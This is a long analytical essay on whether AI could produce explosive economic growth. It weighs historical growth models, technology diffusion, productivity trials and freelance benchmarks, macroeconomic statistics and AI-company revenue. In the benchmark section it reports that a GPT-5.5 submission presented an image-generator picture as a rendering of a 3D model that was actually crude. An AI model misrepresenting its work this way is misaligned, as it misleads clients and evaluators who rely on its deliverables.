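Kremer's loop depends on richer societies having more children. In the late 19th century, people in the richest countries began to have fewer children as their incomes rose, a change called the demographic transition. Open Philanthropy, the foundation where Roodman worked, dates it to about 1880 and notes that growth stopped rising by about 1900 and has been roughly constant since. The change reached the rest of the world later, and global population growth peaked at 2.1% in 1968 before falling by half.

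One commenter on *Modeling the Human Trajectory* found this unsurprising, since models of early growth usually stop working at some point and Kremer had already adjusted his to allow for falling birth rates. Davidson's *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* goes further, arguing that models in which ideas get harder to find can explain both the long acceleration and the century of steady growth that followed, because in these models growth speeds up only while more output leads to more people.

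AI labour could restore that link. If a country could build enough chips and power stations, it could double its number of AI researchers in a year, which it can't do with human researchers by spending more on schools. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* argues that with human workers, doubling times much shorter than 10 to 20 years would require radical changes in fertility, but that this limit might not apply if machines could substitute for people.

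This is the best support that economic history gives to the high forecasts, but it depends on how much human work AI can do. In the past, growth produced more people, each able to do every kind of work that existed. An AI that does only part of a researcher's job would restore only part of the loop, and the weak links would remain. Kremer's model may also overstate the role of innovation in early growth, as Garfinkel argues.

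### How long new technologies take to spread

Even a complete substitute for human workers affects output only when people put it to use. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David described how slowly American factories adopted electricity. Central power stations opened in the early 1880s, but electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the power that drove factory machinery in 1899, and they didn't supply more than half until the 1920s.

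Many early adopters replaced a large steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to every machine. The big gains came when each machine had its own motor. Firms could then build lighter, single-storey factories and arrange machines in the order of the work, but they had little reason to do so while their old buildings were still usable. Manufacturing productivity did not surge until the 1920s, and David found that the spread of these motors could account statistically for about half of the acceleration.

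*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) measured adoption delays for 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, and they adopted newer technologies sooner than older ones. That average includes many poor countries, so it overstates the delay to expect in the United States. But it covers only the time until a country adopted a technology, and the reorganisation that David described comes later.

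Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, apply this history to AI in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building useful products, and people and organisations adopting those products. A laboratory can improve a model in months, but a hospital that uses it has to change its procedures, test for dangerous errors and decide who is responsible for them. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect the economic effects to take decades.

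Karpathy gave Patel a smaller example of the same delay. Programmers already had tools that show what has changed in a file, so an AI system could fit straight into their work. No comparable tools exist for presentation slides, so somebody has to build them.

In a joint article for Asterisk later in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor agreed on several points with Daniel Kokotajlo and other forecasters who expect much faster progress. Both sides accepted that AI would behave like a normal technology until strong AGI existed, and that strong AGI would not behave like one if it arrived and came into use soon, which narrows the dispute considerably. The history of electric motors is relevant to AI that firms have to fit around their employees, but both sides doubt that it would apply to AI that could replace the whole firm.

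People who expect faster diffusion make three claims about AI, and the evidence for them is uneven.

**AI can be copied.** Once a company has trained a model, it can run it on any suitable computer, whereas each factory that switched to electricity needed its own motors. Copying avoids the delay of training each worker, but every running copy needs chips and electricity, so it still takes time to build the hardware.

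**AI can help install itself.** Patel's comparison with a skilled immigrant is about AGI and has no historical data behind it. No earlier technology could redesign a company's procedures or write the software needed to connect itself to old systems. Today's AI can do some of this work, particularly the programming, but adoption also requires persuading managers and regulators. A new company built around AI could avoid much of that persuasion, though it would still need customers and permits.

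**AI has spread faster than earlier technologies.** Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024) that 39% of working-age Americans were using it by August 2024, less than two years after the release of ChatGPT. Personal computers and the internet spread more slowly in their early years. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that most of these people used generative AI only occasionally, so it assisted with between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. People can also try a chatbot on a computer they already own, while the first buyers of a personal computer had to spend thousands of dollars. The comparison shows that access has spread unusually fast, but firms may still be slow to change how they work.

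### What the choice of period does to a forecast

Researchers can get almost any growth rate from history by changing the years and the quantity they extend.

| Record | What it projects |
|---|---|
| American income per person since 1820 | About 1.7% a year |
| World output, with slower population growth and less catching up by poor countries | 2.5% a year or less |
| World output since 2000 | 3.7% a year |
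| World population since 10,000 BC, in Roodman's model | Explosion, median date 2175 |
| World output since 10,000 BC, in Roodman's model | Explosion, median date 2047 |
| Hanson's growth modes over two million years | A doubling time of about two weeks, probably beginning this century |

Davidson calculated that Roodman's model gives a 50% chance of annual growth of at least 30% by 2043. Extrapolating the steady growth of the American economy to the same year provides no indication that such rapid growth is possible.

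A longer record is not automatically a better guide, because the relation between output and population changed within it. If AI remains a tool that people operate, the years since 1880 are the closer comparison, because higher output has not led to many more people in that time. If AI can do a researcher's whole job and firms can manufacture it, the earlier period is more relevant because higher output did lead to more people then, though the data are too poor to predict when a transformation would happen. Neither period includes a machine that could do all of a person's work.

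A forecaster can also give some weight to both possibilities, as Roodman does by combining a conventional forecast with a small chance that the long acceleration resumes. Even a small chance greatly raises the average. For example, suppose there is a 95% chance that the world economy grows 2.5% a year for 25 years and a 5% chance that it grows 30% a year over the same period. The most likely outcome is an economy 1.9 times its present size, but the average outcome is 37 times.

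## Experiments with workers and with AI agents

Researchers can test how much of a person's job today's AI can do, which can't be learned from history. Some experiments compare the work people do with AI tools to the work they do without them. These trials measure assistance, since a person remains in charge of the job. Other experiments measure replacement by giving an AI system a whole piece of paid work and having professionals judge whether the result is good enough. Acemoglu took his savings per task from trials of assistance, while forecasts of explosive growth require replacement.

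### People working with AI

Early trials found large benefits, including the studies of writers and customer service staff that Acemoglu used. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng and colleagues, 2023) describes a trial of GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code, in which programmers had to build a simple web server in JavaScript as quickly as possible. Those with Copilot worked 56% faster, the figure that Aghion and Bunel used in their calculation. Early trials in several fields also tended to find that AI helped less experienced workers most.

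Acemoglu thought this task too narrow to use, and the AI's training data probably included many similar programs. Other studies looked at real work but counted lines of code or completed changes, which rose by 14 to 51%. These counts can rise without people getting more done, because AI may write longer code or programmers may split their work into smaller pieces.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial for METR that avoided both problems. The researchers recruited 16 programmers who had worked for an average of five years on large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and improve. Each programmer listed repairs and additions that the project needed and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the programmer could use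 AI on each task. The 246 tasks took two hours on average. When AI was allowed, programmers could use any tool or none. They mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

Tasks took 19% longer when programmers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The interval only narrowly excludes zero, and 16 people is a small sample. The programmers had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still thought it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts also expected AI to save time, with economists predicting a 39% reduction and machine-learning researchers 38%.

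This is a reason to distrust any estimate that relies on workers' impressions, including the fourfold gain reported by Anthropic's staff. METR (2026) still runs surveys, because they are cheap and can cover questions that a trial can't, but it warns that people struggle to answer complicated quantitative questions accurately. In its May 2026 survey, METR asks separately about speed and about the value of people's output, since someone can finish more work without producing much more of value.

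The slowdown is weaker evidence about programming in general. Becker and colleagues labelled 143 hours of screen recordings and checked 21 possible explanations. They found evidence for five, and concluded that many of the causes were specific to the setting. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code and had strict standards. The programmers knew the projects well, so they probably had less to gain from help than newcomers would. Fewer than half of the programmers had used Cursor before. One participant, in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, admitted holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. The participant also thought it would be a mistake to keep citing the result even three months later.

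### The follow-up trial

METR started a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025. It collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 programmers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial (METR, 2026).

| Group | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 16 programmers, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 of the same programmers, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
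| 47 new programmers, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later intervals include zero, so the trial doesn't establish that AI saved time. METR thinks the true benefit was probably larger than these figures, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join a trial that would take AI away for half their tasks, and 30 to 50% of those who did join said they had kept some tasks out of it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to give up AI.

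Suppose, for example, that a programmer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI, and that AI halves the time for four of them and doesn't speed up the other six. AI then cuts the total from 100 hours to 80, a saving of 20%. If the programmer keeps three of the four tasks that AI speeds up out of the trial, the remaining seven take 65 hours with AI instead of 70, and the measured saving is only 7%.

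Timing the work had also become harder. Some programmers started an AI agent on one task and did something else while they waited, so they couldn't say how long the first task had taken. One programmer completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR concluded that AI had probably made programmers faster by then, but called its data "only very weak evidence" of how much. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside reanalysis, estimates a speedup of 5% to 25% depending on the context, though its author deliberately leaned towards high values to see how much speedup selection might have hidden.

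The interval for returning programmers includes Acemoglu's 27% saving but not Aghion and Bunel's 40%, and the interval for new programmers excludes both. The trial can't refute either assumption, because it probably missed many of the tasks where AI helps most. Newer tools have also overtaken the ones it tested. METR is considering shorter, better-paid trials, fixed tasks that everyone has to do, and trials that assign each person to work either always with AI or always without it. All of these need people willing to work without AI, who will be harder to find as the tools improve.

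### AI working alone on freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on 240 projects that professionals, mostly freelancers, had already completed. The projects include architecture, animation, product design, audio editing and data analysis. An agent receives the client's brief and files and has to deliver finished work without help. The median project had taken a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. A few very large projects raised the averages to 28.9 hours and $633.

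Three evaluators independently compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The majority decides, and the automation rate is the share of projects that pass. The evaluators agreed with one another 94% of the time.

When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%. The projects it completed were worth $1,720 out of a total of $143,991, or 1.2%, so it succeeded mostly on cheaper ones. Evaluators found poor quality in 46% of the agents' deliverables and missing parts in 36%. Some videos lasted eight seconds when the client had asked for eight minutes. The agents did best at sound editing, logos, written reports and code for interactive charts.

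By July 2026 the best rate had risen to 15.8%, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The newsletter Import AI (2026) gave an initial figure of 16.1%. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached 6.3%. The leaderboard in Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* gives no confidence intervals, but if the projects were a random sample of such work, the margin of error for Fable 5 would be about five percentage points. The increase since launch is much too large to be chance. These results predate GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September.

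Part of the increase came from testing the agents under better conditions. At launch, each agent could spend up to $30 on a project. Fable 5 could spend $150, work for up to 24 hours, and revise its work in response to criticism from a second AI agent. The new score fairly measures what AI can now do, but comparing it with the launch score overstates how much the models themselves have improved.

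The budget also affects whether replacing professionals with AI would save money. If every attempt used the full $150, Fable 5 would cost about $950 per successful project, more than the average professional charged. Most attempts cost less than the limit, so $950 is an upper bound, and the cost will probably drop because the price of computing is falling.

Clients would also have to check which results were good. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until its scores for older AI models matched those of human evaluators. The judge then gave GPT-5.5 a rate of 17.9%, nearly three times the rate from human evaluators. One GPT-5.5 submission included a realistic picture of a redesigned bathroom, supposedly showing a 3D model. The picture came from an image generator, and the actual 3D model was crude and misshapen. A judge could discover this only by inspecting the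 3D model in the right software. A client who lacks the skill to do the work may therefore need to hire someone to check it.

### Professional tasks graded against experts

In the same month that the best agent completed 2.5% of freelance projects, AI came close to matching professionals on another test. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study, assembled 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, such as drafting legal documents and preparing financial spreadsheets. The occupations were well paid, done mostly on computers, and drawn from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American GDP. People with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks, which took an expert about seven hours on average.

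For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared the AI's work with a professional's without being told which was which. They rated the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. This figure is less precise than it looks, because graders agreed with one another on only 71% of comparisons and could sometimes identify the AI's work by its writing style. GPT-5 followed instructions and calculated correctly more often, while Claude produced better-looking documents and slides.

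The best models today would probably win or tie well over half of these comparisons, since the scores of OpenAI's models had been rising steadily and several generations of models have been released since. But later results often use a different measure. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, ranked Claude Opus 4.8 first on these tasks, but its score is based on comparing models with one another, so it doesn't measure how often a model matches an expert.

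Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* describes a newer test of 122 long professional tasks with objectively checkable results. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon passes 45.9% of them and GPT-6 Astra 42.6%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a higher score for the model on Agents' Last Exam, 59.3%, possibly because OpenAI used a different version of the test or a different scoring method.

The scores on freelance projects and professional tasks differ so much because the tasks are different. GDPval tasks mostly require documents, spreadsheets and slides, and come with everything the AI needs to know. Freelance projects more often require video, 3D models or several files that have to match. So neither score measures the share of all computer work that AI can do. Agents were no less successful on freelance projects that had taken people longer, so a time horizon would be a poor summary of their abilities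 on those projects.

### Open-ended research

Freelance clients and GDPval's experts specify what they want, but researchers often have to work out which experiment would answer a question. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two AI papers that human researchers had written but not yet published, so the agents couldn't find the answers online. People who had spent months on the same questions could grade the results.

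Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and additional computing power for experiments. The two research questions were how to control the personas that language models adopt and how to detect when data no longer resemble the data a model was built for. The original authors scored the agents' papers 2 and 1 on a six-point scale, both clear rejections.

The agents did all of the engineering except for one software bug, which people had to fix. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Before the trial, nine of eleven collaborators had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. The collaborators' predictions about the papers were more accurate, with a median chance of 30% that the authors would accept them.

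The agents' first ideas resembled those of the human researchers, but the agents tested theirs on small or artificial datasets and gave up on them too early. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both left more than half of their model budget unspent. AI reviewers pointed out many of the same faults as the human experts, and in fifteen rounds the agents' own reviews never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of starting again. Both papers also exceeded the conference's page limit.

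Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, and the agent failed in much the same ways. Two papers are a very small sample, however. The graders also knew that AI had written the submissions and may have preferred their own approach, although the faults they describe seem too basic for that to explain the rejections. Kapoor and Narayanan, who helped lead the study, argue that AI is a normal technology, but they published the reviews and most of the records so that others could check them.

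The study's importance for growth depends on how much AI research is open-ended. Agents have beaten human experts at goals that a computer could check, such as training a small language model faster. If companies can improve AI mainly by pursuing such goals, agents' poor judgement about research questions may not slow them much. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of the leading companies' progress comes from each kind of work. If the open-ended part is essential, it is one of Jones's weak links.

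### Why assistance and replacement give different answers

An AI system can save a person time without completing a single job alone. It might write most of a report that still needs an expert's correction. The reverse is also possible, since an AI that often succeeds alone can slow people down if they spend too long checking its work. Patwardhan and colleagues considered a simple way of working in which an expert tries the AI once and does the task personally if the result isn't good enough. On average, this takes

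time with AI = time to instruct and check + (1 − share of results that are acceptable) × time without AI

| Time without AI | Time to instruct and check | Share acceptable | Average time with AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 hours | 1 hour | 48% | 4.6 hours | −34% |
| 7 hours | 1 hour | 10% | 7.3 hours | +4% |
| 2 hours | 30 minutes | 48% | 1.5 hours | −23% |
| 2 hours | 30 minutes | 10% | 2.3 hours | +15% |

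The first row is close to GDPval, where the average task took seven hours and graders needed more than an hour for each comparison. The last row has tasks as short as those in METR's first trial and a similar slowdown, but its success rate and checking time are invented. In this calculation, a failed attempt is worthless and the expert always notices the failure. Partly useful results would increase the saving, while undetected mistakes would cause problems later.

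The two kinds of experiment also use different tasks. Scale AI says it chose freelance work for the Remote Labor Index because the projects are complete and self-contained. The index leaves out work that requires a team or conversations with a client, and GDPval leaves out tasks that depend on unwritten knowledge or a company's private software. Models performed worse when Patwardhan and colleagues gave them less context. METR's programmers, by contrast, worked on projects they had known for years. Good scores on clearly specified tasks therefore probably overstate how much of a job AI could take over. Trials of AI assistance can understate its effects, because they miss any gains from reorganising work around AI.

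### From tasks to the economy

Neither kind of experiment measures what happens to a firm. If programming takes up 30% of the time needed to release a product and AI halves the programming time, the total time falls by only 15% unless the other work speeds up too. METR's programmers said they chose different tasks when they had AI, so the time saved on a task may not match the value gained.

The effect on the economy depends on prices and on how clients and workers respond. An automation rate of 15.8% doesn't mean that 15.8% of freelancers lose their work, since clients might order more or ask for something new. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with the freelance platform Upwork, found that demand was shifting between services and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours. Mazeika and colleagues argue that people may not always be able to retrain as human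 calculators could, because an AI that could do all of today's remote work would probably also have the general skills to learn new jobs.

Experiments also can't show how well later systems would perform. The best automation rate on freelance projects rose from 2.5% to 15.8% in about nine months. In another nine months, it would reach 29% if it rose by the same number of percentage points, or about 100% if it grew by the same factor.

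## What statistics, firms and AI revenues show

If AI were already saving a large part of the economy's working time, the savings should start to appear in national statistics and company accounts. The American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the US Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). This means output rose by about 1.1% in three months, and would rise by 4.3% if that pace lasted a whole year. Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026) puts the average annual rate since 1947 at 3.1%.

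A single quarter proves little, because growth varies a lot from quarter to quarter. The chart in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) shows growth of 4% in the spring of 2025, 0.2% at the end of that year and 2.2% in the spring of 2026.

Labour productivity measures output per hour, which removes the effect of people working more hours. In the third quarter it rose at an annual rate of 3.6%, as output grew by 3.7% and hours by 0.1%. Over the full year it rose 2.1%, according to *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS). The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) gives growth of 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019. The BLS made these estimates before the Bureau of Economic Analysis raised its GDP figure, so the quarterly estimate will probably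 go up.

AI almost certainly didn't cause the whole improvement in productivity growth of 0.7 percentage points a year, because nearly half of the period since 2019 came before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Even if it had, the effect would be about as large as Aghion and Bunel's forecast and nowhere near explosive growth. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude in a Federal Reserve staff paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, that AI's effect on overall productivity growth appears small so far, and that the improvement mostly predates generative AI. They still think large and lasting effects are likely.

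Imas reads the figures differently in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* He first wrote that the gains found in experiments had not reached the national statistics, but after a large upward revision to total productivity in early 2026, he decided that signs of them were beginning to appear. He may be right, but the revision doesn't show what caused the increase. Carollo and colleagues did most of their analysis in June, so their conclusion doesn't cover the strong third quarter.

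### Building data centres and using AI

AI can raise GDP before it makes anyone more productive, because companies have to build the data centres first. In the government's first estimate for the third quarter, investment in information-processing equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4% and in software at 9.6%, while housing investment fell by 3.3%, according to Boston 25 News' *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026).

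Much of this spending goes abroad. GDP is consumption, investment, government spending and exports, minus imports. If a company spends $30 million on a building and fills it with $100 million of imported servers, investment rises by $130 million and imports by $100 million, so GDP rises by $30 million. Econbrowser makes this point about the third quarter, when AI investment was very large but added less to GDP once imports were subtracted.

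In *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) tried to measure AI investment's net contribution to growth. They added together investment in software, data centres, power facilities and computers, then adjusted for trade in computer equipment. These items contributed meaningfully to growth from the start of 2025 to early 2026, but the amount varied widely because imports offset much of the investment in some quarters. The total also includes ordinary office computers and software unrelated to AI.

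Goldman Sachs estimates that gains in AI-related shares also led Americans to spend more, which added roughly 0.25% to GDP over the past year, according to IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Warns AI Is Cutting Jobs Beyond Silicon Valley* (2026). This effect too depends on what investors expect AI to do later.

Building data centres adds to GDP growth only while spending on construction is rising. If domestic spending on data centres rises from 1% of GDP to 2%, it adds about a percentage point to growth that year. If it then stays at 2%, it adds almost nothing the next year. Jan Hatzius, Goldman Sachs' chief economist, expects the boost from AI investment to peak in late 2026 or early 2027. After that, any lasting rise in growth would have to come from how people use the computers.

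### Why economists can't isolate AI's share

National accounts don't measure AI's contribution separately. When an accountancy firm uses AI to prepare tax returns, any gain appears in the accountancy industry, or among the firm's clients if it cuts its prices. Soto and colleagues looked for faster productivity growth in the industries most exposed to AI. Productivity seems to have grown faster in finance, information and professional services than in less exposed industries, but the trends in all the groups have been fairly consistent over time. A gap that existed before AI might be evidence of its effect only if it has since widened.

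Prices cause a more basic problem. Statisticians usually know how much customers spent on a service and have to divide that spending by a price index to find out how much customers bought. Suppose a translation agency halves its prices and translates twice as many documents. Its revenue is unchanged, so its output also appears unchanged unless the statisticians notice the lower price.

Third-quarter growth in the US shows how much can depend on such an index. Growth was first estimated at 3.4% and then revised to 4.3%, largely because of new data on software prices, according to The Rio Times' *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%* (2026). Consumer spending was the other main contributor. The revision of 0.9 percentage points is larger than most task-based estimates of AI's yearly effect, but it is an annualised figure for one quarter and would amount to less than a quarter of a point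 of actual output.

Software inflation is also becoming harder to measure. Carollo and colleagues report that software prices have risen, perhaps partly because companies have added AI features. If a subscription costs 20% more and now includes a useful assistant, statisticians have to decide how much of the increase is inflation and how much reflects better software. If they count it all as inflation, the improvement won't show up in the statistics.

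Adapting to AI can lower measured productivity at first. Suppose ten of a firm's 100 employees spend a year redesigning its procedures. Their work is valuable but isn't sold, so the firm's measured productivity falls by about 10%. If the new procedures work, productivity later rises by more than the new technology alone would explain. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson called this pattern the productivity J-curve in a 2021 paper. It is a good reason not to treat weak early figures as final. But the early fall can occur with any technology that people expect to succeed, including one that later disappoints, so it can't by itself support a high forecast.

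### Adoption without much profit

The Census Bureau asks a large sample of American firms every two weeks whether they use AI. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the U.S. Economy* (Allen, 2026) puts the share that do at about 18% at the end of 2025. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) shows that it then rose to about 22% in eight months.

Earlier figures from the same survey are not comparable because the Census Bureau changed its question in late 2025, as Gowder notes in a summary of Allen's work for the research group SSTI. The Bureau had asked whether firms used AI to produce goods or services, and it began asking whether they used AI in any business function. A firm that used a chatbot only to write job advertisements could reasonably have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one. Joining the two series therefore produces a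 sudden jump in adoption that comes mostly from the change in wording.

Surveys of executives give much higher figures. American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence* reports that 69% of businesses said they used AI in a survey that central banks and universities ran in four countries between November 2025 and January 2026. Company size probably explains part of the gap, since large firms adopt AI more often and most firms are small. For example, if 90 firms have five employees each, ten firms have 500 each, and only the ten large ones use AI, adoption is 10% when counted by firm and 92% when weighted by employees.

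Neither figure shows how much work AI does. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) surveyed American executives and found adoption "widespread but shallow". The executives thought AI had made their firms more productive, but the measured gains were smaller than they believed. METR's programmers similarly overestimated how much time they had saved. In the four-country survey, *Firm Data on AI* (2026), more than 80% of firms reported no effect on either employment or productivity over the previous three years.

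Large companies are moving from chatbots to agents. *The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, 2026) found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

Optimists about AI can fairly argue that the profit figure may understate its effect. If every firm in an industry uses AI to cut costs, competition may force them all to lower prices, which benefits customers instead of shareholders. The question also counts a company whose profits rose by 0.1% because of AI the same as one whose profits rose by 20%, so the effect could grow while the share of companies reporting it stayed flat. Still, early adopters should be able to profit before their competitors catch up. If agents were already replacing large numbers of employees at low cost, more of these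 companies would probably have noticed an increase in profits.

### From code to finished products

AI's effects should appear first in software, because programmers adopted it early and their work leaves detailed records. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Releases of finished software rose by only 30%, and downloads did not increase to match.

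A simple calculation shows how most of the gain could disappear. Suppose coding took 36% of the work behind each release, AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast, and everything else takes as long as before:

new time per release = 64% + (36% ÷ 2.8) = 77% of the old time

The same team can then produce 30% more releases (1 ÷ 0.77). If coding became instantaneous, the team could still produce only 56% more (1 ÷ 0.64), because the other 64% of the work is deciding what to build, reviewing and testing the code, and fixing what goes wrong. These tasks are weak links in Jones's sense. The 36% share for coding is chosen to match the result, but it is plausible.

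Measures of coding activity can rise without the programmer getting closer to a finished product, so some of the gain that seems to be lost after coding may never have existed. In that case, the original improvement and the bottleneck after coding are both smaller than they look.

Downloads have responded weakly for a different reason, which is that people have only so much time to spend on software. A new app may mostly take users from an old one, though it can still be worth having if it suits them better. But firms that hope to sell far more software now that AI makes it cheap to write will also have to find people who want it.

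These results are evidence against forecasts that multiply a programmer's speedup by the size of the software industry. They are weaker evidence about later systems, because an AI that could also test, review and plan would speed up the other 64% too.

### Jobs

The clearest sign of AI in the labour market is among young workers. Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen use records from the payroll company ADP. Their August 2026 update, *No Widespread Displacement*, found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers.

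This is a relative gap, so it doesn't mean that AI has destroyed 19% of those jobs. If employment in exposed jobs fell by 5% while employment elsewhere rose by 17%, the gap would also be 19%. Soto and colleagues cite other research suggesting that the decline comes more from slower hiring than from layoffs. Technology companies had also hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back when interest rates rose in 2022, around the time ChatGPT appeared. The Stanford economists try to remove such effects by comparing workers within the same firm, but a firm short of money may stop hiring junior programmers before junior salespeople, even without AI.

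Danish records show a much smaller effect. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations in late 2023 and 2024 and linked their answers to official data on pay and hours. It found no significant effect on pay or hours in any of the occupations and ruled out average effects larger than 1%. Users said that AI saved them about 3% of their working time. A worker would save roughly that much if AI cut a quarter of the time from tasks that filled an eighth of the week.

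Both findings can be true. The Danish surveys mostly covered people who already had jobs, so they could have missed graduates whom firms never hired, and they ended before companies began using agents widely. The American gap is a better early warning, but the Danish study is better evidence that ordinary chatbot use did not change most people's pay.

Goldman Sachs estimates that AI reduces American job growth by about 25,000 a month by replacing workers and adds about 9,000 by helping them, according to IBTimes UK. The net loss of 16,000 a month comes to about 190,000 a year, or 0.1% of all payroll jobs. Building data centres has also created jobs, which may disappear when construction slows. Acemoglu expects net losses from AI of less than 2 to 4% over the next five years.

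According to The Tribune, labour's share of output fell to 53.0% in the third quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Growth models predict that this share will fall when machines replace workers. But it had been falling for about two decades before ChatGPT, so the record low is weak evidence that AI is responsible.

### Extrapolating from revenue

The statistics so far support the view that little has changed, but AI companies' revenue supports a very different forecast. Companies usually report this revenue as a run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. A company with $2 billion in revenue in a month has a run rate of $24 billion, even if its revenue over the previous twelve months was far lower.

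*OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (Sherwood News, 2026) gives OpenAI's own figures for 2024 and 2025. *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO* (The Business Times, 2026) gives a higher figure, and *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (Axios, 2026) gives a much higher one, based on unnamed sources. The starting figure for Anthropic comes from the company's September 2025 funding announcement, and the latest comes from a single unnamed source in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (Reuters, 2026).

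| Company | Date | Run rate | Confirmed by the company? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $6 billion | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2025 | Over $20 billion | Yes |
| OpenAI | August 2026 | Over $40 billion | Press report |
| OpenAI | September 2026 | Nearly $70 billion | No |
| Anthropic | August 2025 | Over $5 billion | Yes |
| Anthropic | July 2026 | Over $65 billion | No |

OpenAI's revenue is unlikely to have grown by 75% in about six weeks, so its last two figures probably use different definitions or one is wrong. The calculations below mostly use the lower figure.

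World GDP is about $120 trillion, so 1% of it is $1.2 trillion and 10% is $12 trillion. If revenue is multiplied by the same factor every year,

years needed = ln(target ÷ present revenue) ÷ ln(yearly growth factor)

| Starting revenue | Yearly growth factor | Years to 1% of world GDP | Years to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, $40 billion | 3.3 (its growth from 2024 to 2025) | 2.8 | 4.7 |
| OpenAI, $70 billion | 3.3 | 2.4 | 4.3 |
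| Anthropic, $65 billion | 13 (its growth in the past year) | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| Both, $105 billion | 3.3 | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| Both, $105 billion | 2 | 3.5 | 6.8 |
| Both, $105 billion | 1.5 | 6.0 | 11.7 |

These dates ignore growth in world GDP. Including it would delay the faster cases by only a few months, but the slowest by more than a year. If Anthropic's revenue kept growing at its recent rate, it alone would reach a tenth of world GDP in the summer of 2028. Almost nobody expects that, and the last rows show how much later the date would be if growth slowed.

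The first target is much easier to reach than the second. The research firm Gartner forecast in 2025 that the world would spend about $6 trillion on information technology in 2026. AI companies could therefore earn $1.2 trillion by taking a fifth of existing technology budgets, without replacing many workers. To earn $12 trillion, they would need twice the total of those budgets, so most of the money would have to come from the wages employers now pay or from products that don't exist yet. AI revenue growth that comes from software budgets is poor evidence of how fast AI companies could capture spending on wages.

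AI companies also need computers to serve their customers. Goldman Sachs expected the largest data-centre companies to increase their investment by about 45% in 2027, to $1.1 trillion, compared with an average forecast of 22%. Revenue can grow faster than investment for a while, because better chips and algorithms let companies do more work with each dollar of hardware. But lower costs tend to reduce prices, especially when several companies sell similar models.

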